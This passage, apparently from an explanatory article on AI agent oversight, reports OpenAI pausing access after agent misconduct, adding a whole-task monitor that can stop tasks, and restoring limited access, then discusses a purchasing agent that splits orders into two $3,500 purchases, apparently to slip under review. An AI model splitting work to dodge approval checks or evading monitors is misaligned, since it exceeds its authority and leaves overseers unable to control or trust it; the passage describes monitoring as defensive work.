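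OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also added a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it to alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks, but gave no figures.

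A monitor like this has to recognise the shift soon after it happens, not predict it. For the purchasing agent, that might mean flagging the first split order at step 40, before the agent has a habit to continue. This depends on someone having decided beforehand that two $3,500 orders to the same supplier should be reviewed.
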